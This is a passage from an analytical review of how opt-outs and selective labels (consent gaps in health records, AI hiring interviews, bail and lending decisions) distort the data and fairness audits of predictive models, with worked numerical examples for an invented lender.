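The most worrying result in the review comes from New Zealand's breast cancer registry, an opt-in system that had consent from about 90% of women with invasive cancer. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 13% of the women who had not consented, compared with 3% of those who had, so roughly a third of all women with such advanced disease were in the 10% without consent. A model trained only on the women who consented would have had too few of the sickest patients in its data. However, some of the other women may never have received the form, so the gap doesn't show that sicker women refused. Hospitals also record a cancer's stage. As long as they keep that record, the two groups differ in a recorded trait, though one closely related to survival.

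Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, evaluated the move to opt-in consent at a Dutch hospital that recorded refusals and non-responses separately. Of 101,437 new patients, 65.3% consented, 7.9% refused and 26.8% did not respond.

Refusal and non-response were common in different groups. Among patients aged 80 and over, 6% refused and 40% did not respond, while among those in their thirties, 11% refused and 29% did not respond. Patients born in Morocco or Turkey refused more often (25% and 20%) than those born in the Netherlands (8%). Fertility had the highest refusal rate of the ten busiest departments, at 17%. In genetics, only 6% of patients refused, but 44% did not respond.

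Early in the project, staff tried to telephone 700 patients who had not responded. Of the 363 who gave an answer, 316 (87%) consented. Many had missed the question or thought they had already agreed. An opt-out would have kept these 316 patients in the data. When an organisation relies on the GDPR's consent exception, most of the people missing from its model's data may never have noticed that they were asked.

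### Visitors who refuse online tracking

The remaining data can look better when people opt out. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) studies a company that places advertisements on travel websites. Its software predicts whether each visitor will buy from the site they are on and shows rivals' advertisements to those who seem unlikely to. The company recognises returning visitors by cookies, small files stored in their browsers. When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, it could no longer observe visitors who did not consent to cookies.

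The researchers compared changes in major European countries with changes in countries outside the GDPR. The number of cookies the company observed fell by about 12.5%, and the share of visitors it could recognise again over time rose by 8%.

One likely reason is that some privacy-conscious people had already been deleting their cookies. Someone who deletes them before each of five visits looks like five people who each came once. When that person refuses tracking, five misleading records disappear, and the average remaining record covers a longer period. The 12.5% is therefore a share of cookies, not of people. Another possible reason is that occasional visitors trust a website less and consent less often.

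The prediction software did not become significantly worse at separating buyers from non-buyers, and the researchers thought it might improve in the long run. But the company could test it only on visitors it still observed, so the test could not measure how well the software would have predicted the behaviour of those who refused. Steady accuracy after a wave of refusals is therefore weak evidence that a model still works for everyone. Advertisers also began to bid more for each remaining visitor, perhaps because longer records make it easier to connect a purchase with an advertisement. The higher bids don't necessarily mean that the remaining visitors bought more than similar visitors who left.

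### Applicants who choose a human interviewer

A hiring experiment comes closer to an opt-out from automation. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines. From March to June 2025, the firm randomly assigned about 67,000 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and applicants knew this.

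Among applicants who made a choice, 69.3% of those who came in person and 81.6% of those who applied remotely chose the AI interviewer. Overall, 22% chose a human. This is about four times the current NHS opt-out rate, but the firm asked every applicant in this group to choose, whereas people under an opt-out stay in if they do nothing. The AI could also interview people at any time, including immediately after the invitation, so choosing a human often meant waiting.

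After the interview, applicants took a standard test. Those who had chosen a human interviewer scored higher in language (3.37 against 3.14 out of 6) and analytical skills (49.77 against 47.54 out of 100). The differences remained after Jabarian and Henkel adjusted for gender, how the applicant had heard of the job, previous applications and other recorded facts.

An employer that tests everyone can use the scores to adjust for this difference. When an employer has no test, the choice of interviewer is associated with ability that its records don't contain. If that ability affects job performance, the performance data would be missing not at random. The experiment comes closer to showing this than the health and tracking studies do, but it doesn't show that people who chose a human would have performed differently in the job from people with the same scores who chose the AI.

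The test scores are also in some doubt, because the interview came first and could have affected how hard people tried on the test, or whether they took it at all. To check this, Jabarian and Henkel compared people who chose their type of interviewer with people who were assigned the same type. The differences were in the same direction, but three of the four were no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

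Among applicants the firm assigned to the AI without giving them a choice, 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. An organisation without an opt-out may therefore still lose some of the people who would have opted out, and it won't be able to observe them in a human-run process.

Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi later used the experiment's data to model what applicants' choice of interviewer reveals about them, in work summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. In their model, applicants choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. An employer that takes this choice into account hires more accurately, which disadvantages weaker applicants. Once applicants realise this, they choose strategically. So if a lender started to treat opting out as a sign of risk, the people who opt out next year might differ from those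 who opted out last year.

### Applicants who drop out

Someone who opts out asks to be judged another way, whereas someone who drops out stops taking part, perhaps because the process is long or another employer has made an offer. The two can look identical in a database that records only that no score exists.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran an experiment with real applications for a junior software job. They invited 25,536 applicants to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview, and 25% completed it. Applicants couldn't choose a human interview instead. Recruiters were free to consider those who didn't complete the AI interview, but in practice they considered only those who did.

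The people who dropped out looked much like those who finished. Men were slightly less likely than women to drop out, and each extra year of experience raised the chance by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Experience, education, age, gender and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. People may have dropped out more or less at random or for reasons the data didn't record, so this low figure doesn't show that the gaps in the data were harmless.

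Data on later jobs suggest that at least some of the reasons for not completing the interview were systematic. Five months later, Aka and colleagues looked up 3,641 applicants on LinkedIn, mostly people with strong résumés. A new job was listed by 16.0% of those who had not completed the interview and 22.4% of those who had. Among people who completed the interview but failed it, the figure was still 21.1%, so passing can't explain the whole gap. The researchers think that people who finished were searching harder for work. The comparison did not adjust for applicants' traits. It also measured whether people found jobs, whereas hiring models usually try to predict how well people will do them.

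Other experiments have found that AI in hiring can deter people before any interview takes place. The working paper *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers in which participation was about a quarter lower when they learned that AI would do the matching. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, by Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with roughly 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs. As Aka and colleagues summarise it, requiring a recorded interview assessed by software cut the share who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to leave. In Aka and colleagues' own study, however, a person's predicted chance of passing had little to do with whether they opted out, so an employer can't assume that the people it loses are better or worse than the rest.

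### What applicants say they want

People may value an opt-out for reasons unrelated to a model's accuracy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between pairs of imaginary hiring systems. The researchers randomly varied each system's error rate, who made the decision, and whether the applicant could opt out or appeal, among other features. People were 12.9 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an opt-out, 15.6 points more likely if it offered an appeal, and about 27 points more likely if a human was involved in the decision.

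Respondents valued the opt-out almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted it mainly to escape mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. This weakly supports the idea that many people leave on principle and not because they know something about their own case, which would make opt-outs less of a problem for the data. But the respondents were choosing systems for themselves in a survey where opting out had no drawbacks. The study measured how much people like having the right, and the minority who would use it could have quite different motives.

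### How close these studies come to an opt-out from a decision

| Study | What people refused or left | Difference it found | Does it concern an automated decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tazare and colleagues; Piel and colleagues | Research use of health records | Traits | No, an analogy |
| Lewis and Hardelid | Research use of health records | None measured; assumed outcomes | No, an analogy |
| de Man and colleagues; Lutomski and Manders | Research use, mostly under an opt-in | Traits, including severity of illness | No, an analogy |
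| Aridor and colleagues | Online tracking | How long the company could follow visitors | An analogy: software chose advertisements, but people refused data collection |
| Jabarian and Henkel | An interview with AI | Test scores, also after adjustment for other traits | Partly: AI interviewed, a human decided |
| Aka and colleagues | Finishing an AI interview | Small differences in traits; later jobs, unadjusted | Partly, and people dropped out instead of opting out |
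| Wang and colleagues | Nothing; they stated preferences | None between people who leave and stay | Yes, but an imaginary one |

These studies show that people who leave often differ in traits from people who stay, and that how they differ depends on the setting. None of the studies compares repayment or job performance between people who leave and people with the same recorded traits who stay, so they don't show whether data from a lender's opt-out would be missing not at random.

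Some businesses have the data to compare people who opt out with those who stay. A car insurer that offers a discount to drivers who install a monitoring device has claims records for both those who accept and those who decline. It can compare drivers of the same age, in the same area, with the same type of car. If those who decline make more claims, refusal is related to risk that the insurer's other records don't capture. The insurer should use claims from before the device was available, because people may drive more carefully while monitored.

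A lender that let applicants choose whether to share their bank account history could make a similar comparison. It would compare repayment between borrowers who shared the history and borrowers with the same credit report and income who withheld it. Both groups would need to have passed the same approval test. If the lender used the bank history to reject some of those who shared it, the remaining sharers would repay more often for that reason alone. Either comparison would be only an analogy for opting out of automated decisions, because a driver who hides fast driving has a different motive from an applicant who objects to being judged by software.

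### Checks an organisation can run

An organisation can study its own opt-outs using records it needs anyway to run the human route. The following checks do not require the model to score people who opted out, so they avoid the legal doubts about shadow scoring.

The organisation calculates each group's opt-out rate by dividing the number of people who opted out by the number who received the notice. The invented lender would find rates of 5% in group A and 15% in group B. With 2,000 applicants in group B, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance would not explain the gap. The organisation should repeat the count every month and for each branch or website, because the English figures changed within weeks and some practices had implausible rates. Some people decline to state their race or sex, so people whose group is unknown need their own row. The organisation should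 also record whether someone opted out, withdrew the application or stopped responding.

**Features at intake.** Next, the organisation compares what it knew about people before they chose. For each feature it can calculate a standardised difference:

(average among people who leave − average among people who stay) ÷ standard deviation

Dividing the difference between the two groups' averages by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature normally varies, puts income and age on the same scale. Aka and colleagues used this standardized difference to check that their randomly assigned groups were alike, and in their larger experiment nearly all the differences were below 0.1. A value of 0.5 for irregular income would mean that the lender's remaining data under-represent applicants with irregular income.

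The features must come from the same form, filled in at the same stage, for everyone. If an employee on the human route asks additional questions and corrects the stated income, the two groups' records will differ even if the people don't. The lender can also use all the features together to predict who opts out, which may reveal combinations it would miss by checking one feature at a time, such as self-employed applicants in group B. If the prediction fails, these features don't explain who opts out, but the people who do may still differ in other ways.

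**Outcomes on the human route.** Only the last check can find evidence of data missing not at random. The lender compares repayment between people who left and people who stayed, among borrowers with the same features. But an employee approved the first group and the model approved the second. If 90% of the borrowers on the human route repay, against 80% of similar borrowers the model approved, the people who left may be safer, or the employees may be better at picking good borrowers.

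The lender can separate these explanations by also sending a random sample of the people who stay to the human route, so that the same employees judge both groups by the same standard. Jabarian and Henkel make a similar comparison between people who chose a human and people assigned to one. Employees should not know who opted out, because knowing could influence them. In the hiring experiment, recruiters handling remote applicants couldn't see whether an applicant had chosen the interviewer, but those who met applicants in person could.

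Even this comparison covers only people whom an employee approved, and it needs many of them. Suppose employees approve 490 of the invented lender's 700 opt-outs and 490 people from the random sample, and about 80% repay. The margin of error on the difference between the two repayment rates would be about 5 percentage points. For group B alone, with 210 borrowers on each side and a 70% repayment rate, it would be almost 9 points. A lender that finds no difference after one year of opt-outs can therefore rule out only a large difference, and with three-year loans it will have to wait to learn whether most of the borrowers repay.

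## What lending and bail decisions show about missing outcomes

Nobody has yet measured how an opt-out from automated decisions distorts the data a model learns from. The closest research is on bail and lending, because judges and lenders have always created gaps in the data by jailing defendants and declining applicants. Studies of these gaps show how wrong a model can be about people whose outcomes are missing, and some of their methods also apply to opt-outs.

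### What a model learns from selected outcomes

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk assessment tools for this decision, according to Liu and colleagues. Bail decisions, like lending decisions, produce selective labels, because the outcomes of people who are denied release or a loan stay unknown.

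Let X again be the recorded features and Y the outcome, and let D = 1 if the decision allows the outcome to happen. A lender wants to know P(Y | X), the chance that an applicant with features X repays. Its records instead show P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance that such an applicant repays given that someone chose to fund them. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, stress that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates the second probability.

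Suppose 200 applicants have identical files. A loan officer funds 100 of them and declines the other 100 because of court judgments that the files don't mention. Of the funded applicants, 80 repay, and 60 of the declined applicants would have repaid. The correct repayment prediction for this file is 70%, but a model trained on the funded loans learns 80%. With 200,000 such applicants, its estimate would be more precise but still 80%.

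A different problem arises if nobody with certain features gets the favourable decision. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges release none of them, the data contain no outcomes for them, and a model can only extrapolate from people accused of other crimes. Standard corrections for missing data require positivity, meaning that everyone has some chance of having their outcome observed. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this assumption is rarely reasonable with selective labels, because the cases people find easiest to reject never enter the data.

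De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human decisions to fill in missing outcomes. An analyst first trains a model to predict what the humans will decide. When the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below, say, 5%, the analyst records the humans' judgement as if it were the outcome. The researchers tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county learned whether a child was later removed from home only if a call worker had chosen to investigate.

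Filling the gaps did not change overall accuracy on the real data, probably because there were few calls that workers almost always dismissed. De-Arteaga and colleagues also made an artificial version of the data in which workers dismissed many calls consistently and correctly. On that version, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the dismissed calls, and a test on observed outcomes did not reveal the problem. The method depends on the humans being right when they agree, so if they share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes will reflect it.

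### Contraction: testing a model against stricter judges

Judges differ in how many defendants they release. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues used this variation to compare a model with human judges. Their method, contraction, starts with the most lenient judge's cases, which have the fewest missing outcomes. The model then selects additional defendants to jail until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.

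Suppose a court assigns 1,000 cases at random to each of two judges. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 160 fail to return. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 fail to return. The analyst wants to know how the model would do if it also released 700.

1. Take the lenient judge's 1,000 cases. The judge has jailed 100 of these defendants, and the outcomes of the other 900 are known.
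2. Use the model to rank the 900 released defendants from riskiest to safest.
3. To get from 900 releases to 700, remove the 200 riskiest. Suppose 90 of them failed to return.
4. Count the failures among the remaining 700. There are 160 − 90 = 70.
5. Divide by all 1,000 cases, which gives a failure rate of 7%.

The strict judge's failure rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Both judges had similar defendants, so the model appears to be better at choosing whom to jail. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so a court with much smaller caseloads couldn't distinguish a difference this size from chance.

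Contraction only removes defendants whose outcomes are known, so the analyst never has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. But the analyst can't find out how the model would do at a release rate of 95%, because even the lenient judge released only 90%. Contraction also requires cases to be randomly assigned to judges. If the lenient judge had safer defendants, the comparison would make the model look better than it is.

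The 7% also depends on both the model's decisions and the lenient judge's, because the 100 defendants the judge jailed stay in jail whatever the model predicts. Suppose the model would have released 40 of them. To keep the total at 700, it would have jailed 40 more of the people the judge released, of whom, say, 8 failed to return. That leaves 62 known failures, plus an unknown number among the 40 the judge jailed and the model would have released. The failure rate of the model acting alone could therefore be from 6.2% to 10.2%. Contraction is most reliable when the model agrees with the lenient judge about whom to jail.

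*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes contraction as a heuristic for evaluating models, not training them. A lender could use it to choose between two models, but would still have to train both on selected outcomes.

### New York's bail judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model to predict failure to appear in court, the only risk judges in New York were supposed to consider at a bail hearing. Cases went to whichever judge was working that day. Among cases from the same borough, courthouse, day of the week and year, the defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to how lenient the judge was.

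The judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. A judge might knowingly accept such risks, so Kleinberg and colleagues examined which additional defendants stricter judges jail. A stricter judge who ranked defendants correctly by risk would start with the riskiest people whom a lenient judge releases. Judges in the second most lenient fifth could have made all their additional detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of those detentions came from that group.

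Stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing defendants in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction while raising the share jailed by only 6.3 points. This is strong evidence because lenient judges had released similar defendants, and the court knew whether those defendants appeared.

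The study's best-known figures depend on a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the model had made every release decision, New York could have had about 25% fewer failures to appear with the same number of people in jail, or about 42% fewer people in jail with the same number of failures to appear. They needed the assumption because the model would have released some people whom judges had jailed, and the data couldn't show whether those people would have appeared in court. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that weren't in the records, the estimates would be too optimistic, though the results were qualitatively similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about such reasons.

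To test how useful the judges' unrecorded reasons were, they also trained a second model to predict from the recorded facts alone whether a judge would release a defendant, then ranked defendants for release by its predictions. This imitation did much better than the real judges, when it should have done worse if the judges had gained a lot from what they saw in court. On the whole, the unrecorded factors made the judges' decisions worse. Some of those factors could still have been related to risk, so the result doesn't prove that the outcomes were missing at random.

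A similar analysis of 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large US counties gave comparable results. In a later study of New York, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, as reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Guessing what rejected applicants would have done

Lenders have long used reject inference, a group of methods that estimate the missing outcomes of rejected applicants and use the estimates to build or test a model. The alternative, which credit analysts call the known good-bad approach, is to ignore rejected applicants.

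*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two versions of reject inference by extrapolation. In both, the lender trains a model of default on funded applicants and uses it to predict a default probability for everyone else. One version keeps the real outcomes of funded applicants, while the other replaces those with predictions too. For example, a borrower who defaulted despite a predicted risk of 5% counts as 1 in the first version and as 0.05 in the second, which reduces the effect of individual luck.

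Extrapolation assumes that funded and rejected applicants with the same features default equally often, and it adds no new information about the rejected ones. In the example of the 200 identical files, it would assign the rejected applicants an 80% chance of repaying instead of 60%. It does let the lender train and test its model on the full mix of applicants.

Coston and colleagues combined extrapolation with a search for fairer models. Many models can be about equally accurate and still treat groups very differently. Among all models whose average error is at most slightly higher than that of the lender's existing model, the method finds the one with the smallest disparity between groups. An auditor can use it to check whether a lender could have treated a group better with little loss of accuracy.

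They tested the method on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of all applications but 19.7% of funded ones. They measured disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants.

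Nobody knew whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, so Coston and colleagues simulated both funding decisions and defaults, using probabilities estimated from the bank's data. They could then test every model on all applicants. Models trained with extrapolation ranked applicants more accurately than any model trained only on funded applicants, and only one of the funded-only models had a smaller disparity. When the researchers tested the same models on funded applicants alone, the disparities looked smaller than they were for every method, and the funded-only models also looked more accurate than they were.

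The simulation generated defaults only from recorded features, so the assumption behind extrapolation was true by design. The experiment is good evidence that testing on funded applicants can hide disparities even in this favourable case. It can't show how well extrapolation works if loan officers use facts the bank doesn't record.

Kozodoi and colleagues had better evidence on that question because a lender had granted some loans at random. The outcomes of those loans gave them a test set that represented all applicants. They developed a form of reject inference that assigns outcomes only to selected rejected applicants, and it improved the model modestly. They gained more by evaluating models with a method that averages over the plausible outcomes of rejected applicants. A lender with limited resources should probably correct its tests before its training data.

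### How missing outcomes can reverse a prediction

The errors described so far make a model too optimistic or hide a disparity. In a medical study, missing outcomes appear to have reversed the predictions. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that predict heart attacks and related conditions from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can confirm these conditions only with an invasive test called catheterisation, which most patients don't receive.

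The researchers trained three models on emergency patients who had been tested, to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. The usual measure for such a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. Among tested patients, the models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among untested patients, Schubert and colleagues checked the scores against serious cardiac events in the next 30 days and found AUCs of only 0.381 to 0.478, which means that patients with higher scores were less likely to have an event.

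The reversal happens partly because some heart conditions don't appear on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 50 of them have a hidden condition. Doctors notice alarming symptoms and test 45 of those 50, along with 50 of the healthy patients. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 350 of them are ill. Doctors test 90% of these 1,000 patients, regardless of other symptoms.

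| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients who are ill | 45 of 95 (47%) | 315 of 900 (35%) |
| Untested patients who are ill | 5 of 905 (0.6%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with more danger than an abnormal one. Its predictions are correct for tested patients but badly wrong for untested ones.

To check this explanation, Schubert and colleagues trained separate models on Chinese patients who had all had their heart arteries examined. Models of heart attacks, which often show on an ECG, still worked on the untested emergency patients, with AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. A model of unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

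This pattern fits the explanation well, but cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for the missing diagnosis, and the models were trained to predict a different outcome. Doctors may also avoid giving frail patients an invasive test, and these patients have more cardiac events, which could explain part of the reversal.

Loan officers could produce the same effect. If they fund applicants with weak files only when something unrecorded reassures them, those applicants will repay unusually often for people with weak files. A model trained on these loans would learn that a weak file does not signal higher risk.

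### Two opposite results on fairness

Researchers disagree less than it seems about whether selective labels hurt or help a group that past decisions treated badly. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proves that a model adjusted to be fair on selected data can still be unfair to that group in the whole population. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proves that greater past discrimination against a group can lead a model to favour it more.

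Kallus and Zhou's result concerns error rates. Suppose a lender adjusts its model until it rejects 10% of the funded applicants who repaid, in group A and group B alike. In the past the lender funded 90% of would-be repayers in group A but only 50% in group B. The would-be repayers it declined had weaker files, and the new model would reject half of them in either group. The true false-rejection rates are:

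- group A: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 50% = 14%
- group B: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

An audit of funded applicants finds no gap between groups A and B, although the real gap is 16 percentage points. This residual unfairness arises because the lender's past decisions removed more low-scoring repayers from group B than from group A. If the declined applicants who would have repaid had the same scores as the funded applicants who did repay, the audit would have found the correct rates, no matter how many applicants were missing.

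Rambachan and Roth's result concerns predictions for people with the same features. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 loan applicants, all with identical files. A loan officer can tell from interviews that 50 applicants in each group have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 50 have a 60% chance. The officer lends to anyone in group A with at least a 55% chance but requires at least 80% from group B, so all 100 applicants in group A get loans, but only the 50 most likely to repay in group B do. What a model learns from these loans depends on what its developers train it to predict.

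| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Which group it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment, using funded applicants only | 75% | 90% | B |
| The officer's decision | 100% | 50% | A |
| Repayment, counting declined applicants as defaults | 75% | 45% | A |

The true chance of repayment is 75% in both groups. In the first row, the officer's discrimination makes the model overestimate group B's chance of repayment, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. In the other two rows, the model inherits the officer's bias. An employer that trains a hiring model to imitate its recruiters is in the same position as the lender in the second row.

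Bias reversal occurs only if the officer knows something relevant that isn't in the data, the officer discriminates by requiring a higher chance of repayment from one group, and the developers train the model only on people whose outcomes were observed. Rambachan and Roth assume that those outcomes are recorded without bias and that the model can use group membership or infer it from other features. They didn't study officers who discriminate because they believe false stereotypes or can judge one group less accurately. Bias reversal may not benefit the group, because some borrowers will receive loans they can't repay.

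They illustrated their result with data on police stops in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They kept only the stops in which officers had searched someone, hid the officers' stated reasons for the stop, and deleted some search results to simulate different degrees of bias against African Americans. As the simulated bias grew, a model that predicted who carried contraband rated fewer African Americans as high-risk. Models that predicted the search itself, or counted everyone not searched as innocent, rated more of them as high-risk. These results agree with the theory, but the researchers created both the bias and the hidden information.

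Both results can hold for the same lender. Its model can overestimate how likely group B applicants with a given file are to repay, while the lender's audit fails to show how many group B applicants who would repay have files that the model rejects. To predict the direction of the error, an auditor has to know how past decisions selected people, not just that those decisions were biased.

### Where the comparison with opt-outs breaks down

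None of these studies involved an opt-out from automated decisions, so applying them to one is an inference, but the basic arithmetic is the same. A lender that trains only on people who stay learns P(Y | X, stays) instead of P(Y | X), and the two differ if outcomes are missing not at random. Kallus and Zhou's result also applies. Among people who would repay, those who opt out may have lower scores than those who stay. If this gap is larger in group B than in group A, an audit of the people who stay will understate group B's disadvantage.

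Opt-outs usually remove much less data than rejections do. Repayment was unknown for 55% of the Australian loan applications, whereas 7% of the invented lender's applicants opt out. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants with identical files, the model would learn a repayment rate of 80% when the correct figure is 78%. Opt-outs will usually cause less error than rejections unless they are concentrated among applicants of a particular kind.

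Opt-outs also differ in that the applicant makes the selection. A judge jails people who seem risky, and a lender declines people who seem unlikely to repay, so a missing outcome is weak evidence of a bad one. An opt-out may be unrelated to repayment, or it may reflect something the applicant knows privately, which can be good news, such as that last year's low income was a one-off. De-Arteaga and colleagues' method of treating consistent human rejections as bad outcomes would make no sense for opt-outs, even if every applicant of a certain kind opted out.

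Bias reversal doesn't carry over directly either, because applicants who opt out don't apply a higher standard to one group. The model will underestimate similar applicants if the people who leave are better than their files indicate, and overestimate them if they are worse. In the Philippine hiring experiment, applicants who chose a human interviewer scored higher on tests, which points towards underestimation, but a lender's applicants might well be different.

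The finding that New York judges' unrecorded reasons made their decisions worse is also not very reassuring. The judges were guessing about strangers after a brief hearing. Applicants know far more about their own finances, so their private reasons for opting out could be much more informative about repayment.

In court appeals, too, someone other than the original decider affects which outcomes are observed. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) examines models that predict human rights judgments. Some cases go on from an ordinary chamber of judges to a Grand Chamber, which might decide differently. Nobody knows how the Grand Chamber would have decided the cases that stopped earlier, and the decision to appeal may depend on the likely result. One could fill in the missing decisions by assuming that appeals depend only on recorded facts, but the paper points out that this assumption can't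 be verified. The same assumption about opt-outs can't be verified either.

Lending data already lack some outcomes because of applicants' choices, not only the lender's. The Australian bank counted a loan as funded only if it approved the application and the applicant accepted the terms. Someone who expected a better offer elsewhere might decline, and the bank would never see whether they would have repaid.

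Features can be missing as well as outcomes. A court still has the criminal record of a defendant it jails, and a lender normally has the file of an applicant it declines, so extrapolation can use those records to predict the missing outcomes. If someone has their data erased, there is nothing to predict from. Coston and colleagues had this problem when they audited COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Their data, from Broward County in Florida, contained nothing about defendants who had remained in jail. They found that COMPAS had larger racial disparities than any of the similarly accurate models they considered, but because they did not correct for the missing defendants, this finding applies only to people the county released.

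Contraction fails here because it needs lenient and strict deciders who handle similar cases, and each applicant makes only one choice, about their own case. No lenient decider's records show what the people who opted out would have done under the model. A lender could randomly vary how it presents the choice, so that more people opt out under one notice than another, but that would provide an instrumental variable for correcting estimates, not a way to apply contraction.

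A limited form of contraction might work among the employees who decide opt-out cases. If the lender assigns these cases at random and some employees approve many more than others, it could start with the most lenient employee's borrowers and remove those the model scores worst. This would show how the model compares with stricter employees on people who opted out. It would require shadow scoring, which may be illegal in California, and a large lender, because 700 opt-outs shared among seven employees gives only 100 cases each.

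### What the human route can reveal

Outcomes on the human route are selected twice, first when applicants opt out and again when employees decide whom to approve. Suppose 300 people in group B opt out at the invented lender, employees approve 200 of them, and 160 of those repay. The lender sees a repayment rate of 80%, but only 70% of the 300 would have repaid if all had been approved. The observed rate is higher because employees tended to approve the applicants who were more likely to repay. They also rejected 50 of the 210 who would have repaid, and the lender has no way to identify those 50.

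Correcting for one of these selections doesn't correct for the other. Even if analysts know exactly why employees approved people, they can't tell how the 300 who opted out differ from the applicants who stayed. They also lack outcomes for the 100 whom employees declined, even if they know why people opted out.

Even so, the human route, like the appeals described earlier, can produce outcomes for applicants below the model's cut-off. Suppose employees approve 200 people, 60 of whom the model would have rejected, and 42 of those 60 repay. The lender now has 60 outcomes for a group where it previously had none. If the model had given these 60 people an average repayment probability of 50%, their actual repayment rate of 70% would be a reason to investigate whether the model is too harsh.

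New York's judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Kleinberg and colleagues could therefore check the model's predictions for those released, and found that many did fail to appear in court. If the model had made the decisions from the beginning, those defendants would have stayed in jail and nobody could have tested its predictions about them.

How much a lender learns depends on how often its employees disagree with the model. If they have the same information and apply the same rules, they will approve the same people and add few new outcomes. Disagreement alone doesn't show who is right. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) develops methods to measure whether people who override an algorithm improve its decisions with private information or add their own mistakes, when outcomes are seen only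 for some cases. As with appeals, the lender should record the employee's reasons, or it could wrongly expect other applicants with the same scores to repay as often as the 60 did.

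## How far error rates and fairness audits can be off

When people opt out and a human reviews their applications instead, the lender may learn outcomes for some of them, but it won't have the model's scores. It therefore has to calculate the model's error rates from the people who don't opt out.

### The error in a single rate

Recall that the true false-rejection rate is a weighted average of the rates among people who stay and people who leave. If w is the share of a group's would-be repayers who leave, s the rate among those who stay, and l the rate among those who leave, then:

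measured rate − true rate = w × (s − l)

This is arithmetic, so it holds whatever people's reasons for opting out. Because both rates lie between 0% and 100%, the measured rate can't be off by more than w. If 1% of would-be repayers leave, for example, it is off by at most one percentage point. If the model has the same error rate for people who leave and people who stay, the measured rate is correct however many leave.

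The share w must be calculated among the people in the rate's denominator. For an approval rate, that is everyone in the group, and the lender can count how many of them opted out. For a false-rejection rate, it is only the people who would repay, so the lender has to estimate w.

A fairness audit compares two groups, so the error in the measured gap between them is the difference between the groups' errors. Suppose 15% of would-be repayers opt out in each group, and in both groups the model would reject them 30 percentage points more often than those who stay. Both groups' measured false rejection rates are then 4.5 points too low, but the gap between them is right. At the invented lender, the two groups' errors differ, so the measured gap is wrong.

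### The invented lender's audit

| People who would repay | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 6,080 | 1,190 | 7,270 |
| Stay, and the model rejects them | 608 (10.0%) | 119 (10.0%) | 727 (10.0%) |
| Leave | 320 | 210 | 530 |
| Leave, and the model would have rejected them | 32 (10.0%) | 84 (40.0%) | 116 (21.9%) |
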